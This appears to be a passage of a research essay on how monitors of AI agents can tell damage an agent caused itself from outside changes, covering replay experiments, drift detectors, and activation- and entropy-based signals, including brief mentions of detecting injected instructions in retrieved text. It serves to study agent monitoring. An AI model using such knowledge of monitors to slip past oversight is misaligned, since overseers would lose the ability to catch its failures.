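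This works only if the model has learned what happens after bad actions. If its training data includes only successful runs, it may assign a low probability to the test output from a broken parser, and the detector may wrongly attribute that output to an outside change. Wibowo and colleagues similarly note that the ratio of transition probabilities can differ from 1 because the learned model is wrong, even when the environment hasn't changed.

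*DEEDEE* (2025) tests how well its detectors respond to external changes, but not whether they avoid flagging unfamiliar states that a policy reaches through its own actions. The detectors learned from records of states, actions and next states in three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each test run used a policy optimised for the noise level it faced. Partway through the run, the researchers introduced a lasting external anomaly and measured whether the detectors separated the steps before it from those after it.

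### Changing the predictions on purpose

Gower-Winter and colleagues avoid the need for either model by intervening. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, looks for changes in a data stream that depend on a classifier's predictions. It works in three stages:

1. Divide the range of one input feature into groups. Ignore the normal classifier and predict class 1 in some groups and class 0 in the others. After a fixed number of instances, called a trial, swap the predictions.
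2. Within each trial, compare an early window of instances with a late one. For each class, calculate how the relative frequency of correctly predicted and incorrectly predicted instances has changed.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of changes. If they differ significantly, conclude that the predictions influence the data.

Suppose a bank suspects that approving loans attracts more applicants like those it approved. To test this, it could alternate between approving one group and approving another, keeping to each for a while. If applications repeatedly shift towards whichever group the bank is approving, the approvals are a likely cause, because an outside trend would be unlikely to reverse each time the bank switched.

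The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 instances and ran each setting 50 times. By default, a trial lasted 1,000 instances and each window contained 100. Whenever a prediction matched a chosen target, the simulator made similar instances slightly more common. The detection rate rose with the strength of this feedback and the length of the trials.

When there was no feedback, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. The top of that range is well above the 1% that the test's significance level would suggest, though Gower-Winter and colleagues describe the rate as low. Weak feedback was also hard to detect. In one set of simulations, where matching predictions made similar instances rarer, the detection rate was 10% with no feedback, 4% with the weakest feedback, 50% with feedback ten times as strong, and 100% with feedback a hundred times as strong.

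Ordinary drift can mask self-induced shift. Detection fell sharply when sudden outside changes occurred more often than the predictions switched. Gradual changes did little harm in the simulations, but the researchers say that if a cluster of instances drifts from one group to another before a trial ends, the method may mistake this for feedback or miss real feedback.

CheckerBoard also worked less well when a normal classifier handled some of the instances. A classifier with a strong influence on the data soon pushed the stream to a stable distribution, leaving no further change to detect. ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the input distribution, outperformed CheckerBoard when the classifier caused such feedback. But like other ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN can't distinguish feedback from outside drift.

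The researchers then added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on water-quality and loan data except at the weakest setting, but the method failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class.

An agent would be harder to test this way because a stream contains thousands of comparable instances, while an agent may repair a particular billing report only once. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible or unethical. A developer can't have an agent misread invoices in a live system to test it, but can run the experiment on copies.

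### A matched replay test for agents

In a matched replay, the developer saves the agent's history and environment when an alarm sounds, then creates four versions of the situation. The history is either the original or a cleaned version with the false note about dates corrected. The environment either keeps the broken parser or has a restored one. The same model continues many times from each version. The following success rates are invented:

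| | Original environment | Restored environment |
|---|---|---|
| Original history | 20% | 55% |
| Cleaned history | 35% | 85% |

Cleaning the history adds 15 points in the original environment and 30 in the restored one, so its main effect is the average, 22.5 points. Restoring the environment adds 35 points with the original history and 50 with the cleaned one, so its main effect is 42.5 points. Making both repairs adds 65 points, 15 more than the sum of their separate effects on the original situation (15 + 35). This 15-point difference is the interaction, and it means that in this example each repair works better when the other has also been made, perhaps because an agent that still acts on the false note may break a restored parser again.

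Another comparison is with a fresh agent, which receives the original request but none of the history. If it succeeds 30% of the time in the original environment, the 35% success rate with the cleaned history would suggest that the record of earlier work is slightly useful. If the fresh agent succeeds 60% of the time, the cleaned history probably still contains something harmful, such as another error or a lot of distracting text.

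These comparisons show where the damage is, but not who caused it. If a colleague had broken the parser, restoring it could help just as much. To find the cause, the developer has to go back to a point before the first departure and vary the policy and the outside events separately. In the mixed case, the invented success rates might be:

| | Old date format | New date format |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 85% | 20% |
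| Reference policy | 85% | 80% |

If the format changes first, it lowers the score by 5 points, and the policy change then lowers it by another 60. If the policy changes first, the score stays the same until the new format lowers it by 65. Most of the loss is an interaction, since the new policy does badly only with the new format. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that can estimate Shapley values for such interactions. A Shapley value averages a factor's effect over every possible order, which here assigns 30 points to the policy and 35 to the format. This divides the loss consistently, but averaging over the orders is a convention.

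### What existing replays have found

Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Sinha and colleagues corrected the history in a task with no environment to restore, while SWE-Milestone changed the files and the conversation together.

Jin and colleagues' ChainSWE experiment fills three of the four cells. It used 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, and tested seven models with three ways of managing context. The table shows the average share of bugs fixed:

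| | Correct earlier fixes | Agent's own earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation for each bug | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Same conversation throughout | Not tested | 36.9% |

Replacing the correct code with the agent's own code lowered scores by 22.4 points. Keeping the old conversation made almost no difference on average, although it raised GPT-5.5's score from 42.2% to 46.8%. The results don't include correct code paired with the agent's old conversation, so they don't show whether the conversation does harm in that case.

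When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs, so later bugs were not harder in themselves. When it built on its own code, it fixed 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. Only the agent changed the code in that condition, so the decline is good evidence of self-induced damage.

Jin and colleagues also tried to identify the cause of individual failures. When starting from correct code, agents fixed 48% of the later bugs that they failed to fix when building on their own code. The researchers attribute all of these failures to the accumulated code, but chance could account for many of them. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a certain bug whichever code it starts from, it will succeed with the correct code in about half of the cases where it fails with its own. The difference in average success is stronger evidence that accumulated code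 causes failures, and repeated runs of each bug would help identify which failures it caused.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tested all four conditions of a similar design. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns, each with a simulated user, and inserted an error into the assistant's answer at turn 3. Depending on the condition, the error could enter the assistant's memory, influence the user's next question, do both, or neither. The conversation then continued normally for 12 turns.

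When the error could return through both memory and the user's questions, it raised the share of ordinary answers containing it at the next turn by 58 percentage points in one small model and 64 in the other. After 12 turns, the increase had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error often lasted longer in memory, where a direct question could still elicit it. Memory generally had a stronger effect than the user's questions, and the interaction between the two was mostly negative or close to zero. We would expect a negative interaction if either route alone is often enough to reproduce the error. The comparison somewhat favours memory because it includes only conversations in which the error had successfully entered memory.

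Xiao and colleagues then repaired one or both routes three turns after the error. Restoring the dialogue reduced the remaining error by 27.5%, restoring the memory by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. Replay can therefore show which repair will help most. But all the conversations began with an error in the assistant's answer, so the experiment compares two routes for the same kind of cause and does not test outside changes.

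### How a replay can mislead

A replay must change only what the developer intends to change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run fixed up to one decision and edits only the context there, because a complete rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent failed because of its history needs such a test.

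Counting causes only in finished transcripts can mislead researchers. In one safety benchmark, responses from outside services delivered the malicious content in 84.9% of unsafe runs. But they also delivered it in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the first figure is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that a cleaned history may not match a damaged environment. If the billing agent's history now shows that it read the dates correctly, but the parser still treats them as month-first, the agent may conclude that a colleague changed the file. A test with this combination measures the effect of the text in an artificial situation. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the developer has to restart from before it happened and let both the history and the environment develop from there.

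Cleaning a history can also shorten it, so a fair comparison needs a version of equal length that contains harmless text. Replaying the original action is another useful control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action and lets the agent continue, then reruns the agent from the same point with the original action. If 40% of runs succeed with the replacement and 35% succeed with the original, the replacement has raised the success rate by only 5 percentage points.

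Even an apparently perfect copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly. Five copies of the same state behaved identically to one another, but the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. After the researchers saved and restored this position, every copy matched the original run.

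The final results were the same in every case because the program kept retrying failed tools. A developer comparing success rates over many runs needs the copies to produce the same distribution of outcomes as the original, but doesn't need each copy to reproduce it exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that existing replay methods for agents do not provide the measurements needed to check whether the distributions match.

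### The missing test and signals worth trying

No published study appears to score a novelty detector on cases labelled as self-induced or external. Römer and colleagues separated altered scenes from normal ones, but the failures in altered scenes had mixed causes. Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect responded when a person disturbed a robot and when the towel it was folding started in an unfamiliar position, but both changes were external.

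A direct test could use pairs of runs. In one run, the agent breaks the parser through its own mistake. In the other, the agent behaves correctly and a script makes the identical edit on behalf of a colleague. A rerun with the reference policy would confirm whether each shift was self-induced or external. Researchers could then measure how accurately each detector distinguishes the two causes and how accurately it detects the damage. A detector that reads only the files would have an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing the causes, because the files are the same in both runs. Any better result would have to come from the history or from information about the agent.

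*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to study what agents learn from experience, and this market could provide further cases. In one version, prices don't depend on the agent's trades. In the other, the agent trades against five fixed opponents, and an imbalance between buying and selling affects later prices. Both versions include a comparison in which the agent can't use what it has learned. A test of novelty detectors would also need a reference policy, since even a sensible trader would move prices in the second version.

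A language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, might also help. *Get my drift* (2024) compares activations before and after a model reads retrieved text, and uses the difference to detect instructions that an outsider has inserted. Researchers could make the same comparison before and after an agent reads its own notes. This may not detect the billing agent's error, though, because a false statement about dates contains no new instruction.

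A model's uncertainty about the next token, called entropy, could also indicate whether the model wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy while models read different responses. After the training that turns a language model into an assistant, a model's entropy was three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. In a comparison of five models, each had its lowest entropy on its own responses. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

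The researchers traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. A colleague's note could therefore look like the model's own if the model would have written something similar. An agent can also cause text that it didn't write. The payroll program writes the error messages at step 30, so they would look like outside text even when the agent broke the parser.

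### Why the cause affects the response

One objection is that a monitor only needs to detect when the agent should be stopped, whatever the cause. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robot learning, takes a similar position. It labels runs by whether the robot fails, not by whether the scene looks unfamiliar, so that nobody interrupts a robot that is handling novelty well. This is a good reason to base the decision to stop on the risk of failure instead of novelty or its cause.

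The cause matters more when the developer decides how to respond. If the billing agent broke the parser, restoring the file and removing the false note may be enough. If a colleague changed the parser to handle American invoices, restoring the old version would destroy the colleague's work. The agent would do better to ask about the change or read the documentation for it.

A detector that tells self-induced shift from external novelty is useful when its result can change how the developer responds. Suppose, using invented figures, that rolling back solves 80% of self-induced problems and 20% of external ones, while asking a person solves 70% of both. If q is the probability that the problem is self-induced, rolling back succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, which beats asking a person only when q is above 0.83. If the developer would accept a success rate 20 percentage points lower to save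 the person's time, the threshold falls to 0.5. The detector helps when it can move q across the threshold. If q is already 0.95 and the detector could lower it only to 0.9, the developer should roll back either way.

Rolling back also requires a suitable step to return to. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that most affected the outcome. Restoring the billing agent to step 29 would leave both the false note and the broken parser in place. Restoring the files also won't recall any incorrect invoices the agent has already sent to customers.

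When a safe copy is available, a developer can try a rollback before knowing the cause. If the agent then succeeds in most continuations, the rollback is probably a good response, provided it doesn't undo anyone else's work. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, it needs new information or a person's help. We would expect repeated mistakes in the mixed case, because a rollback returns the agent to the supplier's ambiguous dates, and it may guess wrong again. Telling the agent which format the supplier now uses would address the outside change and prevent the agent's error.
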